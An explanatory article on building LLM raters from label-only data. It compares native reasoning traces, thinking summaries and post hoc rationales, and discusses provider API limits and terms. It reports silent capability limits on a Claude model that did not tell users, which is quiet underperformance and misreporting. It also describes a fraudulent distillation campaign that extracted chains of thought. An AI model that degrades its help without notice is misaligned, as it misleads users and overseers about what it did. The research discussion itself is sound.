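# Post hoc rationales in place of hidden reasoning traces for training and refining LLM raters

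## LLM raters, label-only data and the reasoning that is missing

An LLM rater is a large language model (LLM) that scores texts in place of a human annotator. Researchers and companies use LLM raters, also called LLM judges, to grade chatbot answers, summaries, translations, essays and stories because they are faster and cheaper than a panel of people. The rater receives a text and a codebook, which contains the instructions and scoring rubric a human annotator would get. It returns a rating, often a whole number from 1 to 5.

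Developers want LLM raters' ratings to match the ones people give. The annotators' reasons would help, but most datasets of human ratings contain only the scores. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can stand in for the missing reasons if the developer can read them. Otherwise, the developer can use a post hoc rationale, in which a model that has seen both the text and the human's rating explains how one could arrive at that rating.

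### Why raters and people disagree

One source of disagreement is the codebook. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, introduced HANNA, a set of 1,056 short stories, 96 by people and 960 by ten story-generating systems. Three crowd workers rated each story on six criteria, including complexity (how elaborate the story is) and engagement (how much the reader engaged with it). Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, later gave these stories to LLM raters, and they give their complexity codebook as an example of a vague rubric. A story earns a 1 if it is "very simple with no elaborate elements", a 3 if it has "some complexity but lacks depth in certain areas", and a 5 if it is "highly complex and elaborate throughout". These phrases restate the scale in words and leave open what an elaborate element is and whether a confused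 plot counts as a complex one.

Two models interpreted complexity differently when rating a story with a human rating of 2, and the codebook does not rule out either interpretation. Claude gave the story a 1 because disconnected fragments without a plot have no complexity. A DeepSeek model gave it a 3 because it treated the surreal and disjointed passages as a kind of complexity.

The crowd workers had more detailed instructions than the models did. In the original instructions, a 4 for complexity requires at least two items from a list (complex concepts, realistic characters, an intricate plot, an underlying history, precise descriptions) and a 5 requires at least three. The version that Zhang and colleagues print lacks this list, so a rewritten codebook for complexity may partly restore detail that the workers already had. However, *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek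 and Clavel, 2024) tested four small or early models on the HANNA stories and found that adding the full guidelines did not necessarily improve the ratings. The models ranked the story-generating systems much as people did, but their ratings of individual stories correlated only moderately or weakly with human ones.

Larger models still have this problem. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation between a judge's scores and a person's was 0.21, or 58% of the 0.36 correlation between two people. The judges reached 66% of the human level on hallucinations and 88% on task quality, where a rater can check whether the answer met stated constraints. On the two subjective rubrics,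 the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, so agreement among several LLM raters does not show that they agree with people.

Part of the explanation may be how raters weigh what they notice. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 LLM judges choose between two responses, and separately asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. With two judges excluded for a strong bias towards one position, pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The weights that best predicted each judge's choices from its attribute judgments varied a good deal between judges. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). Even so, a rater can judge the attributes correctly and still choose the wrong response because it misjudges their relative importance.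 An overall label gives little help with this because, as Cao and colleagues point out, it shows which response to prefer but not which attribute judgment or priority to change.

### Labels without reasons

Label-only data consists of items with human ratings and no record of why the annotators gave them. To collect the ratings in HANNA, for example, Chhun and colleagues paid 28 US cents for a task that they expected to take 90 to 120 seconds. Each worker read a writing prompt, a human story for comparison and the story to be rated, typed the name of its first character to prove they had read it, and entered six ratings on a form that had no field for reasons.

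Writing out a chain of reasoning takes far longer than picking a number, few annotation interfaces have a place for it, and Zhang and colleagues note that it is hard to give annotators an incentive to do it well. A number of datasets do include explanations. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021) reviews those in which people justified the correct label, either by highlighting words or by writing a free-text note such as "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." But *ER-Test* (2022), a study of training models on human explanations, observes that even highlighting is costly when somebody must do it for every item.

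Many labels also combine several people's scores. If three annotators give 1, 2 and 3 and the dataset stores a 2, two of them had reasons for a different score. A reconstructed explanation of such a label is a plausible case for the 2, but it may not resemble any annotator's reasoning.

The case for reconstructing reasons starts from how people learn to annotate. A new annotator on a subjective task usually gets a codebook, some rated examples, and an experienced colleague's explanation of each example. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that LLM raters need these explanations as much as people do.

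*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect support from models that reason before they judge. The researchers ran three small Qwen 3 models with thinking mode on and off on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge must pick the better of two responses. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 percentage points and used 1.82 times the computation. Seven worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation. Thinking helped most on the harder comparisons, raising accuracy from 60% to 79% on difficult chat and from 77% to 96% on reasoning items, but only from 95% to 96% on ordinary chat. It also made verdicts more consistent when the researchers swapped the order of the responses or inserted irrelevant remarks.

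On safety items, however, a detailed rubric without thinking scored 95%, while thinking without the rubric scored 88%. The benefit of thinking also depends on model size. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, thinking clearly helped models with 8 billion parameters. Of two models with about 30 billion, one showed no significant gain, and the other improved on reasoning items but got slightly worse on open-ended ones. Story ratings are open-ended, so the large gains on RewardBench are a poor guide to how much thinking would help a strong model rate stories.

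### Three kinds of text about one rating

Three kinds of text can accompany a model's rating, and they are easy to confuse because they all read like reasons. In one invented story, a lighthouse keeper named Tomas finds a bottle on the rocks with a letter inside that bears his name. He spends two paragraphs counting the tins in his pantry, then quarrels about soup with Ada, a woman the story has not introduced. The text stops mid-sentence as he breaks the seal. A human annotator gave the story 2 out of 5 for engagement, which HANNA's codebook describes as "You found one or two things interesting in the story, but no more."

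A native trace is the full text of the reasoning tokens that a model produces before it gives its rating. The model has not seen the human's 2:

> I'm rating engagement only, so the fit with the prompt doesn't matter. The letter has his own name on it, which is good, and I want to know who sent it. Then the story moves to the pantry. Is he putting off opening the letter? That could be tension, but nothing comes of the tins. Then there's soup, and Ada appears from nowhere. I have no idea who she is. The story breaks off at the seal, and I should treat that as the ending. It's mildly interesting, so is it a 3? The letter is the only thing that held me, and the story drops it for most of its length. That is closer to a 2, so I'll say 2.

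A thinking summary is a shortened account of the native trace that a provider returns in its place:

> I compared the strong opening with the slower middle section, considered the abrupt ending, and settled on a low engagement score.

A post hoc rationale is an explanation by a model that has already seen the rating it must explain:

> The letter raises a question that readers will want answered, but the story drops it for an inventory and a quarrel with a stranger, and ends before Tomas reads any of the letter. The story has one interesting idea and doesn't develop it, which fits a rating of 2.

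In the native trace, the model considered a 3 and then gave a reason for moving down. That passage shows where the boundary between two levels lies, which is useful for teaching it to another model. The summary omits the tins, Ada and the 3. The rationale keeps the concrete details and is tidier than the trace, but it includes no discussion of other ratings because its author knew the answer from the start. It also states the rating outright.

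### Forward sampling with rejection

Post hoc rationales take the place of forward sampling with rejection, in which a model reasons and rates without seeing the label, and the researcher keeps only the traces whose rating matches the human's. Earlier researchers used this procedure mainly for problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Zhang and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) instead checked the model's rating against the human's.

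The starting point is a dataset of $N$ texts $x_i$ with human labels $y_i$:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{human}} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

1. The researcher gives the generator, the model that writes the traces, the codebook and the text $x_i$, and withholds $y_i$.
2. The generator reasons and rates $k$ times independently. This yields $k$ pairs $(t'_{i,j}, y'_{i,j})$, where $t'_{i,j}$ is the trace from attempt $j$ and $y'_{i,j}$ is its rating.
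3. The researcher keeps the traces whose rating equals the human's:

$$T'_i = \{\, t'_{i,j} \mid j \in \{1,\dots,k\},\ y'_{i,j} = y_i \,\}$$

4. The first trace in this set becomes $t'_i$, and the researcher stores it with the text and the label as $(x_i, t'_i, y_i)$ in a new dataset, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{reason}}$.

If the generator rates the lighthouse story 3, 3, 2, 1 and 2 in its first five attempts, only the third trace goes into the dataset. Zhang and colleagues set $k = 16$ and sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves enough randomness for the attempts to differ. They used DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as generators because both output complete traces.

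An item gets no trace if none of the sixteen attempts matches the human's rating. If the generator matches that rating with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one match is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $k = 16$, that is over 99% for $p = 0.3$ and 56% for $p = 0.05$. The items most likely to get no trace are therefore those on which the model and the annotators differ most, and a rater has the most to learn from these items. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when this gap is large. A post hoc rationale avoids this problem at the sampling stage because its generator starts from the human's rating, although a later check may still reject the rationale.

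A match proves little, because by the same formula a rater that picked one of five levels at random ($p = 0.2$) would match 97% of the labels within sixteen attempts. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that a trace reaching the human's label is more likely to resemble the human's thinking.

### The datasets and their gold standard

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight rating tasks from five datasets with public codebooks. Some tasks involved rating overall quality, and some involved rating a single aspect of it.

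| Dataset | Texts | Rating tasks | Human raters | Ratings or items retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA | Short stories | Complexity; engagement | Three crowd workers per story | 10,245 of 19,008 |
| Kaggle essay competition | Student essays | Overall quality | Expert graders | All 17,307 |
| SummEval | Summaries of news articles | Consistency with the facts; fluency | Three experts per summary | 5,645 of 6,400 |
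| WMT 2020 | Chinese-to-English translations | Overall quality | Three professional translators per translation | 6,934 of 19,950 |
| HelpSteer2 | Chatbot responses | Correctness; helpfulness | At least three trained annotators per response | All 21,362 |

The last column follows from how Zhang and colleagues set the gold standard, the human rating against which they measure a model. The essay and HelpSteer2 data come with one combined score per item, which they used unchanged. For the other three datasets, they discarded every item whose human scores had a standard deviation above 1.0 and used the median score for each remaining item.

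Two stories that Chhun and colleagues print as examples show the effect of this rule. Workers rated a machine-written story about an exterminator 1, 2 and 3 for engagement. That spread is within the limit, so the story's gold rating would be 2. A human-written story on the same theme received 1, 3 and 4 for complexity, so the rule would exclude it. The rule removes labels that mean little, but it also removes texts that people disagree about, including about two thirds of the translations. Results on the remaining items therefore show how well LLM raters agree with people only where people roughly agree with each other.

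### Measuring agreement

Zhang and colleagues report three measures of agreement between a rater and the gold standard. Suppose people rated four stories 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three raters scored the same stories as follows.

| Rater's scores | Kendall's tau | ICC3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (always one level too high) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 (swaps the two weakest stories) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
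| 2, 3, 2, 3 (stays near the middle) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.0 |

Kendall's tau, their main measure, concerns order alone. It takes every pair of texts and counts the pairs that the rater puts in the same order as people do ($n_c$) and the pairs it puts in the opposite order ($n_d$). For $n$ texts without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four stories make six pairs. The rater in the second row orders five correctly and one incorrectly, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means reversed order. Ties are common on a five-point scale, and some versions of tau correct for them, which would raise the third rater's tau from 0.33 to 0.41.

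ICC3 is a form of the intraclass correlation coefficient, which *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes in general as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here the variance of interest is the real difference between texts, and the rest is noise. ICC3 measures consistency and ignores a constant offset, so the rater in the first row scores a perfect 1.00. The version for absolute agreement penalizes the offset, so the same rater scores 0.77. A gap like this between the two versions is a sign of systematic bias.

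Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the rater's scores and the human scores, so lower is better. The first and third raters are both off by one level on every story, so each has an error of (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1, but the third ranks the stories far worse. A wrong ranking is harder to fix than a constant offset, which can easily be subtracted, so there is good reason to look at tau before the error.

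Before any refinement, Zhang and colleagues gave the original codebooks to four 2025 models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Averaged over models and tasks, tau was 0.316, ICC3 was 0.388 and the mean squared error was 2.025. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.316 means that a model ordered about two-thirds of pairs the same way people did. The mean squared error corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4 levels. Tau ranged from 0.142 for summary fluency to 0.428 for story complexity. Story complexity had the best agreement of the eight tasks even though its rubric is a prime example of a vague one, so vagueness alone cannot explain where raters fail.

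Human agreement on the stories was also limited. Chhun and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.56 for complexity and 0.46 for engagement. They used a version of the coefficient for the average of three workers, so these figures are not directly comparable with ICC3, but they show that even a panel's averaged score contains a good deal of noise.

### What the stored reasoning is for

The stored texts have two uses. In fine-tuning, a developer further trains an open-weight model on the traces and labels so that it learns to write out the reasoning and then the rating. In codebook refinement, an LLM finds patterns in many traces and uses them to rewrite the codebook, so a developer can steer a model without training it.

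Forward sampling needs the generator's full native traces, but leading proprietary models return at most a thinking summary. For such models, Zhang and colleagues tried post hoc rationales. The generator receives the text and the human's rating and writes several candidate explanations. These may contain rating leakage, which is anything that reveals the rating without giving a reason for it, such as the closing words "fits a rating of 2" in the lighthouse example. Stripping removes this leakage. A second model, the verifier, then reads the stripped rationale and must arrive at the human's rating. This label-recovery check replaces the comparison of ratings used in forward sampling.

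## What proprietary models return instead of their reasoning

Forward sampling with rejection fails at its last step when the model is proprietary. The developer can still compare the model's rating with the human's, because both are visible, but has no native reasoning trace to store with the model's rating.

Developers send prompts to proprietary models and receive responses through an application programming interface (API). As of late 2026, the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return a model's reasoning only in encrypted form, with at most a readable thinking summary.

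### Claude, OpenAI's models and Gemini

Anthropic's Claude models return their reasoning in thinking blocks. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, describes each block as a text field plus a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Developers cannot read the signature, but they can send it back so that Claude can draw on its earlier reasoning in a later turn. The text field is either empty or holds a summary written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. No display setting returns the raw chain of thought.

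Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary of their reasoning by default. Newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, leave the thinking text field empty unless the developer opts in to the summary. Even then, Claude may skip thinking on a simple request and return no thinking block. If Anthropic's safety systems redact part of the reasoning, the API returns that part only as encrypted data.

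OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens either. According to its *Reasoning models* guide, developers only get a summary if they request it, and they may first have to verify their organisation. The kind of summary depends on the model. For example, OpenAI's computer-use model offers a concise one and o4-mini a detailed one. Developers can also request the reasoning tokens in encrypted form to include in later requests. The guide's examples use GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's documentation for its current models, *Using GPT-6*, still refers developers to the guide.

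Google's Gemini models return thought steps, which always have an encrypted signature and can also have a summary. Summaries are off by default. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, a summary may be empty even when developers have turned summaries on, for instance because the request needed little reasoning.

All three companies charge for reasoning that the caller cannot read. In one of OpenAI's examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, and one of Google's has 297 thought tokens and 171 output tokens. Omitting Claude's reasoning summary makes the answer start sooner but does not lower the price. Post hoc rationales do not avoid this charge, because a reasoning model usually also thinks before it writes the rationale, and developers cannot turn thinking off on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

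### Open-weight models

The developer or hosting company that runs an open-weight model can read everything it generates. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models write their raw chain of thought to a separate channel before the final answer. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI describes this text as meant for analysis and safety research, and says its hosted models will not offer access to it "for the time being".

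For gpt-oss, OpenAI extended its response format so that one response can include both the raw reasoning and a summary of it. The format could also return raw reasoning from OpenAI's hosted models, but OpenAI's policy is to withhold it.

### Why a summary is poor training text

A developer could run forward sampling as usual and store the thinking summaries of the matching attempts in place of the hidden traces, but this has several problems. The providers' documentation establishes only some of them.

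| Problem with the summary | What the providers state | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| It is compressed | Anthropic bills for the full reasoning, and the number of tokens billed does not match the visible text | How much a given summary leaves out |
| Another model wrote it | Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a separate summarizer | How this affects a rater that learns from the text |
| It may be empty | Anthropic and Google list cases in which it is | How often this happens on rating tasks |
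| Its style may change | The amount of detail differs between models | That it may also change on a single model without notice |
| It may lack the step that settled the rating | Anthropic states that summaries preserve the "key ideas" | That a rejected rating is not always one of these ideas |

The missing comparison between ratings does the most harm to a rater. A language model chooses each token based on the text before it, so a rater trained on native traces can learn to write out a comparison, like the one between a 3 and a 2 in the lighthouse trace, and then use it to choose a number. The lighthouse summary contains no such comparison. A rater could learn to produce summaries like it for every weak story and still write nothing that distinguishes a 2 from a 1 or a 3.

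An example in OpenAI's guide has the same weakness. The model answers a question about the capital of France in six words. The summary is about seventy words long, and most of it describes how the model planned to present the answer, keeping it brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. It gives almost no reason for the answer itself.

Providers may also deliberately leave material out of summaries. OpenAI describes a summarizer that reviews the chain of thought and blocks harmful content. This suits a chat product, but a rater that scores texts for toxicity would need to learn from the passages that such a filter might remove.

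Neither a summary nor a post hoc rationale is a native trace, but the developer writes the instructions for the rationale. The developer can require details from the text and a comparison with the neighbouring ratings, and can discard a rationale that fails the label-recovery check. Summaries are less of a problem for codebook refinement, since even a short remark that a model treated a confused plot as complex points to a gap in the rubric. However, the summarizer might omit that remark.

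### Why providers hide the reasoning

Anthropic's main concern is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers especially want Claude's thinking, and that a model trained on it may gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. To prevent this, the company encrypts thinking blocks, and in 2026 it tightened the rules for reusing them. Thinking blocks can also contain private information. On several recent models, a block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one, which helps keep a leaked transcript from exposing its reasoning.

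The reasons OpenAI gave in 2025 concern end users. A raw chain of thought may contain harmful content or reveal developer instructions that users were not meant to see. OpenAI therefore advises developers who build chat products on gpt-oss to show a summary instead. These reasons hardly apply to a researcher who stores traces for training and shows them to nobody. Anthropic's argument does apply to this researcher, because Anthropic wants to prevent people from training other models on Claude's reasoning.

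Developers have good reasons to want the full text. If a rater gives the lighthouse story a 4, it may have misread the rubric, missed that the story breaks off, or given the mysterious letter too much weight, and each mistake needs a different correction. The providers partly agree. docs.rs' *openai-client-base 0.13.0*, the documentation of a library for OpenAI's API, describes the reasoning summary as useful for debugging. Anthropic notes that on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the summary are more detailed, which helps developers improve their prompts. Claude Mythos Preview no longer provides these detailed opening lines.

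The argument from auditing is less clear. The article *GPT-6 Astra*, about the OpenAI model of that name, argues that an audit needs evidence people can check. Readable reasoning only partly meets that standard because it may not show how the model reached its answer. For an LLM rater, agreement with human ratings it has not seen is better evidence, and a developer can measure it without any trace.

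A related dispute in June 2026 concerned hidden limits. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had made Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping with some requests about developing frontier LLMs, and that the model did not tell users when this happened. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what it is asked or tell the user that it won't, and Anthropic later decided to make the limits visible. If such a limit had applied to a request for rationales, the developer would have had neither a notice nor a reasoning trace to explain the poor results.

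### What the terms of use allow

All three companies forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. They make different exceptions, and these matter for a rater that learns from a proprietary model's text.

OpenAI's exceptions are the most specific. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, customers may use output to develop models that mainly categorise, classify or organise data, as long as they do not distribute the models or sell access to them. They may also fine-tune OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service. A rater for internal use that returns a number from 1 to 5 looks much like a classifier. The case is less clear if the rater writes a paragraph before the number, although rating is still its main purpose. If the developer publishes the rater's weights, the classifier exception no longer applies, and it matters whether the rater competes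 with OpenAI's products.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* say that customers own the outputs but may not use Claude to build a competing product or train competing models without express approval. Its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train specialised tools that do not compete with Claude, such as systems for sentiment analysis and content categorisation. The same page prohibits general-purpose chatbots, models for open-ended text generation and, without qualification, "Using Outputs as training targets for models".

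Read literally, that last item would prohibit the classifiers that the same page allows. Anthropic may have meant it to cover only competing models. But a rater fine-tuned on Claude's rationales uses Claude's outputs as training targets, so a careful developer would get written permission first.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbid developers from using the API to develop competing models or to extract or replicate the underlying models. Google's later terms keep the ban on competing models and add one on reverse engineering. The ban on competing models has no exception for classifiers, so a developer would have to argue that a narrow rater does not compete with Gemini.

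Codebook refinement raises fewer problems because it does not change any model's weights. If Claude reads a set of rationales and proposes a sentence on whether a confused plot counts as a complex one, the developer gets a better codebook without training a model on Claude's output. How the developer uses the codebook still matters, because OpenAI's restriction covers using output to "develop" a competing model, which is broader than training one. The restriction may apply to a company that uses the refined codebook to grade answers while it trains a rival chatbot, or that guides the training with a fine-tuned rater's scores.

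These are interpretations of the wording, and the companies revise their terms, so developers need to check the current version before generating data.

### Asking about a rating without asking for the trace

Some Claude models also have classifiers that block requests for their internal reasoning. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists these refusals under the category "reasoning_extraction". The usual trigger is a prompt that asks the model to put its thinking in the response, verbatim or in a fixed format. Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the Fable models may refuse such a prompt.

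An ordinary prompt for an LLM rater can trigger these refusals by accident. A developer might ask for structured output with a "reasoning" field followed by a "rating" field, and Anthropic lists such reasoning fields as a common cause. Anthropic charges for these refusals even when they arrive before any output. It tells developers to change the prompt and doesn't recommend another model for retries. It therefore makes sense to test the prompt on a few items before sending the whole dataset.

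Developers can still ask Claude for a short explanation of its answer or the evidence behind it. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* that its classifiers do not affect conversational questions such as "why did you do that?"

A request for a post hoc rationale asks Claude to explain a rating that a person chose. Claude has not rated the story, so it has no earlier reasoning to reproduce. It may think before it writes the rationale, but the developer does not ask to see that thinking. The developer needs a brief explanation with evidence from the story, so the prompt should ask for that.

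Whether the developer may train a model on the answers is a separate question. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes a similar request as part of an unauthorised campaign. Anthropic accused the AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the internal reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step, which produced chains of thought for training. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that it served as a reward model, whose scores guide another model's training.

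Both kinds of exchange resemble work on LLM raters, where a rationale request also starts from a finished judgment and asks for the reasons behind it. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but it objects to competitors using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's capabilities into their own models. A school board that wants explanations of its teachers' essay scores, for a rater that only it will use, is doing something quite different.

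An honest project may still look like a distillation attack. Anthropic treats large volumes of very similar prompts in a narrow area as a sign of distillation, and it has built detectors for prompts that elicit chains of thought as training data. Collecting one rationale for every item in HelpSteer2 would take more than 21,000 prompts that differ only in the item and its rating. Collecting thinking summaries instead would not remove the risk, because Anthropic counts attempts to extract the summarized thinking of Fable 5 and 5.1 among distillation attacks. Getting written permission first would at least settle whether the project is allowed.

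### Whether an open-weight generator is enough

The developer must first decide whether to use a proprietary generator. An open-weight model outputs complete traces, so forward sampling works without a substitute for them, and the model's licence applies instead of an API provider's terms. The developer also controls how an open-weight model samples its answers, whereas current Claude models reject any temperature other than the default, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever a GPT-6 model reasons.

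A trial on a few hundred items can show whether an open-weight model is good enough. The developer runs forward sampling on these items and measures the share of single attempts that match the human rating, since even random guessing would match nearly every label at least once in sixteen attempts. This share is most informative when calculated separately for each rating level, because a model that gives nearly every story a 3 will match well on the 3s and fail on the rest. Reading some of the matching traces can also show whether their reasons fit the text.

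If the open-weight model does well at every level and its reasons make sense, the project does not need post hoc rationales. If it rarely matches the human ratings on some items, it can write rationales for those items, so the dataset still contains no proprietary output.

A proprietary generator makes sense when its explanations of the difficult items are clearly better and its provider's terms allow the intended use. A developer who wants a proprietary rater can still use an open-weight generator, because a codebook refined from the open-weight model's traces is ordinary text that the developer can put in any model's prompt.

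## Generating an explanation from the item and its rating

Zhang and colleagues describe how they generated post hoc rationales in a single sentence. A model sees the text and the human's rating, then writes several explanations of how one could arrive at that rating. They do not name the model, say how many explanations it wrote or mention whether it saw the codebook. Their appendix includes the prompts for rewriting a codebook but not the prompt for post hoc explanations. Their code is public, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment exactly can look there for the missing details. Everyone else has to make these choices themselves, with some guidance from earlier work on explaining known answers.

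### Rationalization in STaR

The best-known early version is from 2022. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted to teach a language model to reason using questions that came with answers but no worked reasoning. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in a loop:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for each training question.
2. The researchers keep the rationales that end in the correct answer.
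3. They fine-tune the original model on these rationales and return to step 1 with the improved model.

This is forward sampling with rejection, with one attempt per question in each round. The loop eventually stalls because the model gets no training signal from the questions it fails. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues added a step they called rationalization, in which the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a rationale in the same style as before.

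For CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, they put the word "CORRECT" beside the right option. One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart". For addition problems, they gave the sum first, and the model had to write out the digit-by-digit working and then repeat the sum. They kept a rationale only if it ended in the correct answer, and they left the hint out of the stored training example, as if the model had found the reasoning unaided.

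| Measure | Without rationalization | With rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| CommonsenseQA training questions used | 69.7% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| GSM8K training questions used | 25.0% | 28.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, hinted rationales covered 8.5% of the training questions, and the model also learned to answer more of the remaining questions without a hint. On GSM8K, they covered only 0.5%, and the run with rationalization lasted ten rounds longer, so the small gain is weak evidence that rationalization helps. Rationalization clearly sped up learning on addition. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round of training, whereas without hints the model had to do well on shorter sums before it improved on longer ones.

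Of these tasks, CommonsenseQA is the most like rating on a five-point scale, because a guess is right about 20% of the time and a correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found several kinds of bad rationale that passed their filter. In one, the model argued that learning about science would increase knowledge, and therefore the answer was "increased knowledge". Another came from experiments in which the model saw some hints during training. The question was where Billy had waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model argued for the airport but then answered "train station", the option marked correct.

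An LLM could do the same with a story by arguing for a rating of 3 and then writing 2. A filter that checks only the final number would accept this, so Zhang and colleagues have a second model read the explanation without the number.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried raising the sampling temperature instead of giving hints. This made the trained models worse because more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' forward sampling, which makes sixteen attempts at a temperature of 1.0, carries the same risk, although their generators are far more capable than GPT-J.

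### What the label changes

Probability theory gives a precise account of how hinted text differs from the traces that forward sampling keeps. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat reasoning as a hidden variable that links a question to its answer. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) takes the same view. For a text $x$, a human rating $y$ and a piece of reasoning $r$, Bayes' rule states

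$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(y \mid x, r)\, p(r \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

$p(r \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator writes this reasoning given only the text. The next factor, $p(y \mid x, r)$, is the probability that it then gives the human's rating. This probability is 1 or 0 if the reasoning states a rating. The denominator, $p(y \mid x)$, is the generator's overall probability of matching the human on this item.

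Forward sampling with rejection draws exactly from $p(r \mid x, y)$, the distribution of reasoning $r$ given the item $x$ and the human's rating $y$. The generator produces $r$ with probability $p(r \mid x)$, and the researcher keeps it with probability $p(y \mid x, r)$, the chance that the generator's rating matches the human's. Multiplying these probabilities and dividing by $p(y \mid x)$, the share of all attempts that the researcher keeps, gives $p(r \mid x, y)$. Each stored trace is therefore reasoning that the generator wrote without seeing the human's rating, in an attempt where it reached the same rating.

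The drawback is poor coverage of items for which the model rarely produces the given rating. Phan and colleagues note that the expected number of attempts per match is $1/p(y \mid x)$, which grows quickly as agreement falls.

| Chance of a match per attempt | Average attempts to first match | Items matched within 16 attempts | Attempts needed to match 95% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 99.7% | 9 |
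| 0.05 | 20 | 56% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 15% | 299 |

Suppose a dataset has 600 items in the first row, 300 in the second and 100 in the third. Sixteen attempts per item would yield traces for about 598, 168 and 15 items, respectively. The hardest items would make up 10% of the original data but only 2% of the data with traces. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes the same point about mathematics problems, where a fixed number of attempts per problem favours the easy ones.

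A generator with the label in its prompt writes whatever usually follows a request to explain a given answer. It therefore samples from a distribution $q(r \mid x, y)$ that differs from the posterior $p(r \mid x, y)$, which would come from applying Bayes' rule to the model's unaided reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues wrote both distributions as $p(r \mid x, y)$.

The two can differ, as in the lighthouse story. Suppose the generator gives the story a 2, as the human did, in 30% of unaided attempts (the figures here are invented). Suppose we then sort the generator's explanations by their main reason.

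| Main reason for the 2 | Share of all unaided attempts | Share of matching attempts, $p(r \mid x, y)$ | Share when shown the 2, $q(r \mid x, y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the letter is interesting | 24% | 80% | 50% |
| Ada's arrival is confusing | 6% | 20% | 15% |
| The prose is flat | 0% | 0% | 35% |

The generator criticizes this story's prose only when asked to explain a low rating. Flat prose might be what bothered the annotator, or it might be a stock complaint that fits any weak story. We can't tell which from $p(r \mid x, y)$, because it describes the generator's reasoning, not the annotator's.

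For the same reason, a draw from $p(r \mid x, y)$ is not always the better text. If the generator reaches the human's rating once in a hundred attempts, that attempt may rest on a misreading. For instance, it might leave out the letter and describe the story as dull. An explanation generated with the label shown could easily be sounder. Showing the label is therefore most justified on the items where the generator and the annotators disagree most, but on those items there is little or no unaided reasoning to compare the explanation with.

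### Shortcuts in hinted critiques

The closest test on a model that judges texts comes from the AI company DeepSeek. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own criteria for each case, writes a critique of the responses, and then scores each response from 1 to 10.

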